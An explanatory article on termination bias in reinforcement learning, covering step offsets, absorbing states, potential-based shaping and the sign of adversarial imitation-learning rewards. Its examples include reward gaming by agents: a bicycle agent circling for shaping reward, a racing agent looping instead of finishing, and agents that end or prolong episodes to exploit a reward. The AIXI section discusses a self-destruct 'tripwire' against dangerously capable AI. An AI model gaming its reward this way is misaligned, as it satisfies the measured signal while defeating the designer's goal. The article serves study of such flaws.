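# Termination bias in reward learning: why agents prolong or end episodes, and how to detect it

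## Episodes, terminal states and the sign of the reward

Termination bias is a tendency of some learning systems to prolong a task or cut it short for reasons that have nothing to do with the task. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Many tasks can end at different moments, such as when a walking robot falls over or a chess player wins or resigns. If the program receives a little reward at every moment before the end, whatever it does, it can gain by putting off the end. If it receives a small penalty instead, it can gain by ending soon. Both a person who writes a reward by hand and an algorithm that infers one from human examples or judgements can make this mistake. The mistake is harder to spot in a learned reward because nobody chose the numbers.

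### Reinforcement learning in brief

The standard vocabulary comes from the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook. A learner, the *agent*, interacts step by step with everything outside it, the *environment*. At each step the agent receives a description of the situation, the *state*, and picks an *action*. One step later it receives a number, the *reward*, and enters a new state. The agent acts according to a *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in every state. An *episode* is one run of the task, such as one game or one trip through a maze.

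The agent's aim is the largest total over time, which may mean passing up a reward now for more later. That total is the *return*:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, the return is the sum of the rewards. With γ = 0.9, the tenth reward in the sequence is multiplied by 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, before it is added. Discounting also keeps the total finite when a task never ends. A reward of +1 at every step then adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Training adjusts the policy to raise its expected return, which is the return averaged over chance events in the environment and the agent's random choices.

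In the textbook setting, a person writes the reward. A maze-running agent often gets −1 for every step before it escapes, and an agent that balances a pole on a moving cart can get +1 for every step on which the pole stays up. For many real tasks nobody can write such a rule, because, as Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) argue in *DERAIL*, designers cannot foresee everything that users want, let alone put it into code. Researchers therefore often learn the reward from people. They may start from demonstrations and look for a reward under which the expert's behaviour scores well, or start from comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two short clips of behaviour. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe the usual method for comparisons in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Researchers assume that the probability of preferring a clip is a logistic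 (S-shaped) function of the difference between the two clips' summed rewards, and they choose the reward function that makes the collected answers most likely. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent on the learned reward, adding up the numbers exactly as it would for a hand-written one.

### What comes after the end

A *terminal state*, such as the maze exit or the fallen pole, ends the episode, and no reward counts after it. *Truncation* means stopping an episode from outside, usually at a time limit, when the task could have continued. The two can look identical in a training log because the data stop in both cases.

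Terminal states and time-limit cutoffs differ in how much future reward the agent should expect. If an agent earns +1 per step with γ = 0.99 and could continue indefinitely, it still has 100 points of discounted reward ahead of it when a time limit cuts the episode off. A learning algorithm that treats the cutoff as a terminal state values that future at 0. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, call this a common mistake when the time limit serves only to make training more varied. When the limit is part of the task, they treat the ending as a genuine termination and recommend including the time remaining in the agent's input.

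To compare an episode that ends with one that does not, the textbook introduces an *absorbing state*, a notional state that the agent enters after the end and never leaves, and in which every reward is zero. An episode with three rewards of +1 then becomes the endless sequence +1, +1, +1, 0, 0, 0, …. Its return is 3 whether one adds up the first three terms or all of them, and the two sums are also equal when rewards are discounted.

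Conversely, stopping the sum of rewards at the end of an episode is equivalent to continuing it forever with a reward of zero. This causes trouble because a programmer whose code simply stops counting at the terminal state has assigned a value of zero to everything afterwards. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) observe in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that algorithms that learn from demonstrations commonly contain this assumption, often implicitly.

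The zero point of a hand-written reward does no harm as long as the designer keeps it in mind. The −1 per step in the maze makes being inside worse than being out, and the +1 in pole-balancing makes balancing better than having dropped the pole. Nobody chooses the zero point of a learned reward, so the reward may rank good steps above bad ones correctly and still be entirely positive or entirely negative.

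### A constant added to every step

Suppose that a learned reward equals the true reward plus a constant c on every step before the episode ends. Call c the *step offset*. Over an episode of T steps it adds to the return

S = c + γc + γ²c + … + γᵀ⁻¹c.

Multiplying by γ and subtracting cancels all but two terms, S − γS = c − γᵀc, so that

S = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) if γ < 1, and S = cT if γ = 1.

Here, the agent's behaviour can affect only the episode length T. If T is the same for every episode, the offset changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. If T varies, the offset rewards or penalises longer episodes regardless of what happens in them.

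Knox and colleagues state more exactly that the constant is harmless if, from each state, all possible continuations have the same length. A *variable-horizon task* has at least one state from which continuations can differ in length, and most tasks that stop on reaching a goal are variable-horizon. The constant is harmless in a *fixed-horizon task*, whose episodes all last the same number of steps, and in a task that never ends, where it adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* includes the proof for endless tasks as an exercise, and the next exercise is to work out whether the result also holds for maze running.

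It does not, and the algebra gives the reason. The difference between the endless total and the total for T steps is

c/(1 − γ) − c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) = cγᵀ/(1 − γ).

This is what the absorbing state would have contributed if the offset had applied there too, but its reward stays at zero. In a variable-horizon task, a constant "added to all the rewards" therefore changes only the rewards before the episode ends, shifting them relative to those after it.

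Without discounting, adding an offset c to the reward at each step reverses the order of a short policy and a longer one with a lower true return once c is greater than (G₁ − G₂)/(L₂ − L₁), where G₁ and L₁ are the short policy's true return and average length, and G₂ and L₂ are the longer one's. In a maze with a reward of −1 per step, leaving after 3 steps has a return of −3 and leaving after 10 has a return of −10, so the threshold is 7/7 = 1. Any larger offset makes the reward per step positive and gives the longer route the higher return. Knox and colleagues give the same case in a small grid world, where changing the −1 to +1, or to any positive value, makes every optimal policy avoid the goal.

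Learned rewards can easily include a constant offset. When a person compares two clips of equal length, adding a constant to every step's reward changes both totals by the same amount, so the comparison can't reveal the constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes the same ambiguity when a learner uses the optimal advantage, a measure of how far an action falls short of the best available one, as a reward. It proposes explicitly including the absorbing state's zero-reward steps, which turns the task into one that never ends. In adversarial imitation learning, the reward is computed from a classifier's estimate of whether behaviour looks like the expert's. Some common formulas for this reward make every step positive or every step negative, whatever the demonstrations contain.

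### Three steps against ten

Suppose an agent can either finish a task in 3 steps or wander until the episode ends after 10. The learned reward is the same on every step, whichever it does.

| Reward per step | γ | Return for 3 steps | Return for 10 steps | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 5 | wandering |
| −0.5 | 1 | −1.5 | −5 | finishing |
| +0.5 | 0.9 | 1.36 | 3.26 | wandering |
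| −0.5 | 0.9 | −1.36 | −3.26 | finishing |

For γ = 0.9, the factor (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) is 2.71 for three steps and 6.51 for ten, so discounting narrows the gap between the two returns from 3.5 to 1.9. The longer episode still has the higher return, because the factor grows with T for every γ above zero. Discounting does limit how large the return can get. An agent that wandered forever at +0.5 a step would collect 5 in total, whereas without discounting its return would grow without limit.

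A real learned reward is seldom this flat, and one might expect a bonus for reaching the goal to put things right. Add a bonus B on the final step, and let the wandering agent reach the goal too, only later. Without discounting the returns at +0.5 a step are 1.5 + B and 5 + B, so no bonus helps, however large. With discounting, putting off the goal by one step costs the agent (1 − γ)B and brings in γc. Finishing promptly therefore has the higher return only if

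B > cγ/(1 − γ).

For c = 0.5, the bonus must exceed 4.5 when γ = 0.9 and 49.5 when γ = 0.99. The condition does not depend on the lengths 3 and 10. The closer γ is to 1, the larger the bonus a small offset can outweigh, and in practice γ is usually close to 1.

Removing the offset does not guarantee that an agent finishes quickly either. In a puzzle from the textbook, a designer gives a maze robot +1 for escaping and zero at all other times, without discounting, and sees no improvement. Every escape has a return of 1, whether it takes three steps or three thousand. The designer wanted the robot to hurry but left that out of the reward, so the lack of improvement is not due to bias.

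### Survival, completion and endings that are failures

Whether an offset hurts depends on whether ending the episode is a failure or a success. In a *survival task*, longer episodes are better. Examples are pole-balancing and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode stops when it gets into a bad pose. A positive offset encourages the agent to keep going, as the task requires, but a large enough negative offset makes it worthwhile to fail at once. In a *completion task*, the agent should end the episode soon by succeeding. A negative offset encourages this, but a large enough positive offset makes it worthwhile to avoid finishing.

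Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, draw this division and add a case they think imitation-learning researchers had neglected, in which an episode can end in success or failure. They take their examples from a collection of small grid worlds. In one, the agent must open a red door and then a blue one, but the episode ends as soon as the blue door opens, whether or not the red one is open. In another, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In a third, the agent must cross a room with lava near the walls, and reaching either the lava or the goal ends the episode.

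When both lava and a goal end the episode, a per-step reward of either sign can lead to the wrong behavior. Suppose the lava is 2 steps away, the goal is 10 steps away, and there is no discounting. At −0.5 per step, walking into the lava has a return of −1 and reaching the goal has a return of −5, so the agent needs a goal bonus of more than 4 to prefer the goal. At +0.5 per step, it does best by avoiding both. The negative reward would have seemed to work in an empty room, where reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode. Success there doesn't show whether an algorithm has learned where the goal is or only to end the episode.

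Referring only to the sign of the reward is a slight simplification. A designer can also specify pole-balancing with discounting and a reward of −1 on failure and zero at all other times. No reward is positive, but longer episodes are still better because a later failure is discounted more. The agent's incentive depends on how the total reward still to come if it continues compares with the zero that follows the end of the episode.

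### Two meanings of "termination bias"

The term *termination bias* has different scopes in different papers. Freire and colleagues use it both when an agent ends episodes early and when it prolongs them as far as possible. Either can happen when terminal states have a value of zero, depending on the sign of the learned reward elsewhere. In this wider sense, the term covers any tendency of a reward or learning rule, independent of the task, to make agents end or prolong episodes. *Prolonging bias* is the tendency towards longer episodes, and *ending bias* is the tendency towards shorter ones. Jena and colleagues call prolonging "survival bias" and use "termination bias" only for ending.

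Designers choose by hand when episodes should end, so the ending rule reveals something about the true reward, which a learner can exploit without learning from the human data. This *information leak* is a property of the task, not the algorithm, so correcting an algorithm's bias does not remove it. The developers of the software library imitation point out in its documentation that a learner can solve pole-balancing, or the task of driving an underpowered car up a hill, by finding out a single bit, the sign of the reward.

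## Loops and early exits under hand-written rewards, 1998 to 2017

Termination bias appeared in rewards that designers wrote themselves, often through *reward shaping*, the practice of adding small rewards on the way to a distant goal. An agent rewarded only at the goal may wander for a very long time before reaching it by chance, so the designer adds rewards to guide it. If the added rewards around a loop total more than the agent loses by going round it, the agent does better to keep circling than to reach the goal.

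In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and then drive it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a reward whenever it headed for the goal, and heading away from the goal carried no penalty. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it collected reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

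The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduce the problem to four positions in a row with a goal beyond the last. Each move between positions costs 1, the move into the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. If every forward move between positions also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward and a step back, which used to cost 2 in total, together earn 1. Every extra round trip before the goal therefore raises the agent's return by 1, and the agent can still collect the 100 points at the end. The bonus applies only to forward moves, so it isn't a step offset, but over a round trip it has the same effect as an offset of 1.5 per step, which is more than the step costs.

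Other hand-written rewards have produced similar loops. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent that circled in a racing game instead of finishing the race. In an example from Brown University course slides (2024), a soccer robot with a bonus for reaching the ball "vibrates" against it and never tries to score.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which works rather like height on a hill. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

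F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In Klassen's example, the four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9. A forward move gains 3 as before, but a backward move now loses 3, so the total reward for a round trip is again −2. Without discounting, the extra rewards around any closed loop add up to zero.

The general result follows from adding up the extra rewards over T steps, from the starting state s₀ to the last state s_T:

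[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. In a task that never ends, with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the first term on the right goes to zero. That leaves only −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot change because it depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, which preserves the whole ranking of policies.

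Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward that is not potential-based can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer can assume more about it. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result by showing that potential-based shaping is the only safe addition even when the designer has certain kinds of knowledge about how one state leads to another.

The theorem leaves the choice of potential open. Klassen points out that the best possible return from each state would be an ideal potential, since the agent would then have almost nothing left to learn, but a designer who knew those returns would hardly need the agent. Ng and colleagues tried a rough estimate of these returns in a grid world with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise.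 They estimated that the agent would get about 0.8 squares closer to the goal per step, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. On a 10 × 10 grid, that gives −22.5 at the start and 0 at the goal.

### The potential of the last state

The zero potential at the goal matters because real episodes end. After T steps, the return still includes the term γᵀΦ(s_T), and the agent can influence when and where the episode ends. Suppose the last state has a potential of 10 and γ = 0.9. Ending after 3 steps adds 7.29 to the return, while ending after 10 steps adds 3.49, so the shaping favours an early end. If the potential is −10, the same amounts are subtracted from the return, and the agent gains by prolonging the episode.

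When a task has several endings, their potentials can also make the agent choose the wrong one. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which a state with a potential of zero has two exits. The first earns nothing and has a potential of 1000, while the second earns 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the first exit is worth 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent takes the exit that earns nothing whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

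The theorem still holds because it treats the end of an episode as an absorbing state where shaping continues. Each step there earns γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T), and from step T onwards these rewards have a discounted total of −γᵀΦ(s_T), which cancels the leftover term. A program that stops adding rewards when the episode ends leaves them out. Grześ therefore requires the last state of every episode to have a potential of zero. He criticises Ng and colleagues for ignoring the potential of goal states, although Klassen's summary of their theorem does set it to zero for tasks without discounting.

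Leaving out the shaping reward on the final move only, as Grześ had earlier suggested, looks like an easier repair but fails. The sum of shaping rewards then stops one step sooner, at γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁) − Φ(s₀), so the agent is drawn to the ending whose second-to-last state has the highest potential.

The zero rule has one exception. Without discounting, if every episode reaches a goal, all the goals may share a potential C, because every episode then gains the same C. For example, the single goal in Klassen's row of positions has a potential of 9, which does no harm. With discounting, even a shared potential is unsafe, because γᵀC depends on T.

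Grześ also applies the rule to time limits. The state reached when time runs out should have zero potential in that episode, though it may keep its usual potential in others. This is right for a learner that treats the cutoff as a real ending. Some learners instead estimate the reward still to come after the cutoff, as Pardo and colleagues recommend when the limit serves only the training. That estimate already contains −Φ(s_T), so these learners should keep the state's usual potential.

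The condition also matters when several agents learn together. In a two-step coordination game that Grześ analyses, two agents can end up with +10, +9 or −10. A large enough potential on the −10 ending makes that ending a stable outcome, from which neither agent gains by deviating alone. More recently, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) build the condition into their definition of shaping in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* by fixing the potential after the last step at zero.

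### A final payment that cancels the offset

The zero rule also gives the repair for a step offset. Let every state before the end have the same potential, −c/(1 − γ). An ordinary step then earns

F = −γc/(1 − γ) + c/(1 − γ) = c.

A constant c on every step is thus a form of potential-based shaping, which is another way of seeing why it is harmless in a task that never ends. In an episode that does end, the last state must have zero potential, so the last step should earn

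0 + c/(1 − γ) = c + γc/(1 − γ).

The offset by itself pays only c on that step. What is missing is a final payment of γc/(1 − γ), the value at that moment of receiving c on every later step forever. With the payment, the offset adds

c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) + γᵀ⁻¹ · γc/(1 − γ) = c/(1 − γ)

to the return, whatever the length of the episode.

For c = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the terminal reward is 4.5. In a 3-step episode, the offset contributes 1.355 and the discounted terminal reward contributes 3.645. In a 10-step episode, they contribute 3.257 and 1.743, so the total is 5 in both cases. The terminal reward equals the threshold for the goal bonus in the earlier example, so the agent has no preference about when the episode ends.

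The agent has to receive the compensating terminal reward at every ending, including failures. If the designer gives it at the goal but not when the agent falls into lava, it is just a goal bonus, and the offset still distorts the choice between dying and continuing. When c is negative, the terminal reward is negative too, so the agent can no longer escape the per-step penalty by ending the episode.

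The terminal reward needed to compensate for the offset c grows quickly as γ approaches 1. For an offset of 0.5, it reaches 499.5 at γ = 0.999. Without discounting, no finite terminal reward works for episodes of unlimited length, but with a limit of N steps the designer can add c(N − T) at termination, which is c for each unused step. The designer also has to know c. This is easy for a hand-written reward, but nobody knows the offset of a learned one, so Kostrikov and colleagues have the algorithm learn a reward for the absorbing state, which serves the same purpose.

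### Death as a zero-reward state

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found the same dependence on the zero point in a theory of ideally intelligent agents. They start from AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that can learn any computable environment. AIXI considers all such environments, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but researchers can prove theorems about it.

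AIXI describes an environment by the probabilities of the agent's next observation and reward, and these probabilities may add up to less than 1. Such a description is called a *semimeasure*. The theory allows the shortfall because it is impossible to tell in general whether a program will ever halt. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death. If an action leads to one observation with probability 0.5 and to another with probability 0.4, the agent receives nothing with probability 0.1. The agent chooses each action in response to its latest observation, so if none comes, it never acts again.

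They compare this with a more familiar model, in which a dead agent enters an absorbing state and receives the same observation and reward forever. The two models give every policy the same value if the reward in the death state is zero, because the missing 0.1 contributes nothing to the expected reward in the first model and 0.1 × 0 in the second. The agent thus behaves as if death had a reward of zero, although nobody specified that reward.

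Two theorems follow for an agent that knows its true environment. If no reward is negative, it never takes an action that means certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action as soon as one is available. Suppose that staying alive earns 0.6 at every step. Martin and colleagues define value as a weighted average of the rewards, so living has a value of 0.6 and death has a value of 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward, which is a step offset with c = −1, moves the allowed range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0. Living then has a value of −0.4, while the value of death is still 0. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number would not change the agent's behavior, because each reward would keep its sign.

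The reversal happens only if the reward for death stays fixed while the other rewards shift. If the designer models death as an explicit state and subtracts 1 there too, death is worth −1 and the agent avoids it as before. Subtracting 1 from the reward at every step after death is equivalent to making the compensating adjustment gradually over time.

The theorems also depend on the signs of the rewards and on the certainty of death. The first requires some available action to have a nonzero value, since otherwise the agent may have no reason to prefer living. Neither theorem shows what happens when rewards can be either positive or negative. An agent with a positive reward range may still risk death. For example, an action with a 10% chance of death and a value of 1 if the agent survives is worth 0.9, which is more than a safe life worth 0.6. Martin and colleagues warn that agents people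 can actually build may behave differently.

Agents that must learn about their environment never observe their own death, so they can come to underestimate the risk of dying. If AIXI is weighing the true, dangerous environment against an otherwise identical safe one, the odds of the dangerous environment fall by a factor of 0.9 each time it survives a step that had a 10% chance of killing it. After 20 such steps, they are at 12% of their starting value. In the long run, AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it is following goes to zero, whatever the true risk. It can still believe that a cliff it has never jumped off is fatal, because staying away gives it no evidence either way. The effect of the zero reward after death, whether it attracts or repels a learning agent, therefore depends on whether the agent still expects that an action could kill it.

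Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a "tripwire" against dangerously capable AI. An agent built to seek its own end would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself further. They concede that such an agent would itself be a safety risk and that it would be hard to give it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself. Their theorem also contains no threshold of competence; the agent takes the first certain exit it has. The designer would therefore have to make the exit too difficult for a harmless agent but easy enough that a dangerous one would reach it before doing any damage.

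## Adversarial imitation learning and its one-signed rewards, 2016 to 2018

In adversarial imitation learning, the sign of the reward depends on the formula that converts the classifier's output into a reward. Two of the three common formulas can produce only one sign. One rewards every step and the other penalizes every step, whatever the classifier learns.

### Training against a classifier

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is *behavioural cloning*, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. It tends to need a lot of data, because small errors take the agent into states that the expert never visited, where it makes larger errors. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward that explains the expert's behaviour, but many of its algorithms must solve a reinforcement learning problem every time they adjust the reward.

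Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proposed a cheaper method, known as GAIL. It adapts an idea from image generation, where one neural network produces pictures and a second network learns to tell them from real ones. In GAIL the second network, the *discriminator*, learns to tell the agent's state-action pairs from the expert's. Training repeats one cycle:

1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions. For Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, Ho and Ermon recorded 50,000 pairs per cycle.
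2. Adjust the discriminator so that it separates these pairs from the expert's more accurately.
3. Compute a reward for each of the agent's pairs from the discriminator's output D. The more a pair resembles the expert's behaviour, the higher the reward.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning on these rewards, with a limit on how far it can change at once.
5. Return to step 1 with the new policy. Hopper took 500 cycles.

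As the agent improves, the two sets of pairs become harder to separate. Once the agent visits every pair exactly as often as the expert does, no classifier can do better than guessing, and the best output is D = 1/2 everywhere. Ho and Ermon cite an earlier theorem showing that only the expert's own policy produces the expert's frequencies, so an exact match means the agent has copied the expert.

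GAIL worked well with very little data. From four Hopper demonstrations, each thinned to about 50 state-action pairs, it reached an average score of 3,614, compared with 3,571 for the expert and 51 for behavioural cloning.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a reward that people could keep and use again in a changed environment. GAIL's discriminator is no use for that, they point out, since after perfect training it outputs 1/2 for everything. Their method, AIRL, goes through the same cycle but builds the discriminator around a learned function f:

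D = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)).

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy gives to action a in state s. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s) because D and 1 − D have the same denominator. The agent thus receives f plus a bonus for actions it seldom takes.

In the full version, f is the sum of a reward estimate and a shaping term γh(s′) − h(s), where h is a learned potential. The shaping term can absorb whatever depends on the particular environment, so the reward estimate can be reused in a new environment. Fu and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot by disabling and shrinking two of its legs after learning the reward. A policy retrained on AIRL's reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward and −59 for the GAIL policy trained before the change.

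Their theory recovers the true reward only up to a constant, which they treat as harmless in their proof because adding it "does not change the optimal policy". In a variable-horizon task, though, the unknown constant is a step offset, and it remains in the reward when someone reuses that reward there.

### Three formulas and two meanings of D

These papers define D differently. In Ho and Ermon's paper, D is the probability that a pair came from the agent, and the policy minimises log D. Fu and colleagues use D for the probability that the pair came from the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues use the first convention for the training objective and the second for their worked example. A programmer who trains D under one convention but takes the reward formula from a paper that uses the other will reward the behaviour least like the expert's. From here on, D is the probability that a pair came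 from the expert, and logarithms are natural.

In this convention, GAIL's cost becomes the reward −log(1 − D). The table gives its values beside those of the two other common formulas.

| Reward | Possible values | D = 0.05 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | never negative | 0.05 | 0.69 | 3.00 |
| log D | never positive | −3.00 | −0.69 | −0.05 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | either sign | −2.94 | 0 | 2.94 |

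All three rewards increase with D, so they rank state-action pairs identically. The third is the sum of the other two. They differ in how their values compare with the zero reward that follows the end of an episode.

The reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, so the agent collects reward at every step, however badly it behaves. This biases it toward prolonging episodes. The sign follows from GAIL's derivation, in which Ho and Ermon put an infinite penalty on any cost function that is not negative everywhere, and a negative cost is a positive reward.

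When the reward is log D, every step's reward is negative, which biases the agent toward ending episodes. Suppose an agent in a survival task already copies the expert perfectly. D is then 1/2, so each step earns −0.69, and with γ = 0.99 the return from continuing forever is about −69. If the discriminator gives a fall D = 0.05, falling over at once ends the episode with a return of about −3, so the agent does better by abandoning the behaviour it has just learned.

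The two-signed formula gives zero at perfect imitation, so it leaves no offset there. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) explains the three formulas through the ratio of the expert's frequency for a pair to the agent's, which equals D/(1 − D) for an ideal discriminator. AIRL's formula rewards pairs that the agent visits too rarely and penalises, equally strongly, pairs that it visits too often. GAIL's formula acts almost entirely by rewarding the first group, and log D almost entirely by penalising the second. Either one-sided signal is reasonable for matching the expert's frequencies, but the matching argument does not cover what happens when the episode stops.

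*Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning* (Dsouza, 2022) describes it as common for researchers to choose the reward formula to suit the task, using log D for mazes and −log(1 − D) for games such as Pong and Breakout, where the player should keep the game going. This choice biases the agent towards ending or prolonging the episode, which is a good part of what it was supposed to learn from the demonstrations.

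It may also explain an odd result in Ho and Ermon's experiments. In one task, an underpowered car has to drive up a hill. It loses a point at each step, and the episode ends when it reaches the top. GAIL's positive reward should therefore have kept the car from reaching the top, yet with a single demonstration GAIL scored −102, close to the expert's −99 and far above a random policy's −200. Either the bias toward longer episodes was too weak to matter in this task, or the experiment used a different formula from the printed one.

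### A loop that earns more than the expert's path

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the prolonging bias with two ordinary states, 1 and 2, and a goal. State 1 leads only to state 2. From state 2 the agent can go to the goal, which ends the episode, or back to state 1. The expert goes from 1 to 2 to the goal. Suppose the agent makes one detour and goes 1, 2, 1, 2, goal.

For each move, an ideal discriminator trained on equal numbers of expert and agent moves outputs the move's frequency among the expert moves divided by the sum of its frequencies in the two sets.

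| Move | Share of expert's moves | Share of agent's moves | D | −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| 2 to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.099 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

With γ = 0.99, the returns are

expert's path: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78

path with detour: 0.693 + 0.99 × 0 + 0.99² × 0.693 + 0.99³ × 1.099 = 2.44.

(The paper prints the two rewards as 0.3 and 0.477 because it takes logarithms to base 10. That rescales every reward by the same factor and leaves the comparison unchanged.)

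The discriminator correctly classifies the backward move as one the expert never makes and gives it the lowest possible reward, which is zero. The detour then earns 0.679 for a second trip from 1 to 2 and loses only 0.022 because the agent reaches the goal two steps later.

Write r₁ for the reward of the move from 1 to 2 and r₂ for that of the move to the goal. The expert's path has the higher return only if

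r₁ < r₂(1 − γ²)/γ.

For γ = 0.99, r₁ would have to be about 2% of r₂, but it is 63%. The inequality holds only for γ below about 0.73, far lower than the usual values. Kostrikov and colleagues conclude that whether GAIL converges to the expert's policy with this reward depends on γ, and that the workable values depend heavily on the task.

The next round of discriminator training hardly corrects this, even though the agent now behaves less like the expert. If the agent makes n detours per episode, the move from 1 to 2 is still half of all its moves, so D for that move stays at 1/2 and the reward at 0.693. Moves to the goal become rarer, which raises their reward to log(n + 2). But the agent gains by finishing sooner only if that reward exceeds about 34.5, which takes roughly 10¹⁵ detours, and a real episode would reach its time limit long before then.

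Even an agent that starts as a perfect copy of the expert has an incentive to take the detour. The discriminator gives D = 1/2 on both of the expert's moves, so the expert's path returns 1.38. If the agent tries the detour once and the discriminator gives the backward move D = 0, the detour still returns 2.05.

Both of the other formulas discourage the loop, because the backward move's reward becomes very negative as D approaches zero. In this task, unlike pole-balancing, the agent can stop accumulating negative rewards only by reaching the goal.

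The same failure occurred in a less artificial task. Kostrikov and colleagues had people in virtual-reality headsets steer a simulated robot arm, aiming to reach a block in as few steps as possible. An agent trained on 600 of these demonstrations, with the reward −log(1 − D) and the usual treatment of episode endings, did not learn the task at all.

### Why a reward with both signs also fails early

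AIRL's formula can reward good steps and penalise bad ones, and it has no offset at perfect imitation. It can still produce termination bias early in training, when the agent is far from perfect imitation. The discriminator soon learns to distinguish the new agent's poor behaviour from the expert's, and D is then close to zero nearly everywhere the agent goes.

Suppose an agent learning to walk can either fall after one step or stumble on for ten, with D = 0.05 at every step. Each step earns log 0.05 − log 0.95, or about −2.9. With γ = 0.99, the return is −2.9 for falling and about −28 for stumbling on, so falling is the better policy under this reward, although the expert never falls. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents trained with this reward commonly learn to finish episodes early instead of imitating the expert, and that training becomes unstable in survival tasks. Ending episodes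 early also keeps the agent from reaching later states, where it might have resembled the expert more closely and earned positive rewards.

The negative tilt fades as the agent improves, but some of it remains. With an ideal discriminator, the reward is the logarithm of the ratio that Chirra and colleagues use, the expert's frequency divided by the agent's. Its average over the agent's own steps is minus the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two distributions, a measure of difference that is zero only when they match, so the average reward is negative until then. Individual steps can still have high enough rewards to make continuing worthwhile, particularly once the agent is fairly good, which is why the formula often works eventually if the agent gets through the early phase.

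In a completion task whose only exit is the goal, the early tilt can pass for learning.

### Hopper without demonstrations

If the sign of a reward formula can by itself push an agent in the right direction, some of the success credited to imitation may come from the formula. Kostrikov and colleagues tested this by fixing the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every state and action, with no training and no demonstrations. With the reward −log(1 − D), the agent then received 0.693 at every step, whatever it did.

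On Hopper, the agent scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and outperformed behavioural cloning. This score suggests that the agent had learned to stay upright but not to hop forward. Hopper's true reward includes a survival bonus, in the standard version one point per step for up to 1,000 steps, so a robot that only stays upright for the whole episode scores about 1,000. A constant positive reward is enough to teach an agent to stay upright, but it gives no extra reward for hopping forward, which earns the other two thirds of the expert's score.

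The constant reward beat behavioural cloning when cloning had little data, so the comparison is less damaging than it sounds. Kostrikov and colleagues followed Ho and Ermon in keeping only every twentieth step of each demonstration to make imitation harder, and they note that cloning competes with GAIL when given the full recordings. Cloning's score also depends steeply on the number of demonstrations. In Ho and Ermon's experiments on Hopper, cloning scored 51 with four thinned demonstrations, 1,026 with eleven and 3,384 with twenty-five.

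Still, GAIL's score of 3,614 is only about 2,600 points higher than that of an agent with a constant positive reward. The demonstrations account for that difference, which is large but can't be measured without the constant-reward control. Comparing GAIL only with a random policy, which scores 14, would credit the demonstrations with almost the entire score. In pole-balancing, an agent might achieve a perfect score without learning anything from the demonstrations.

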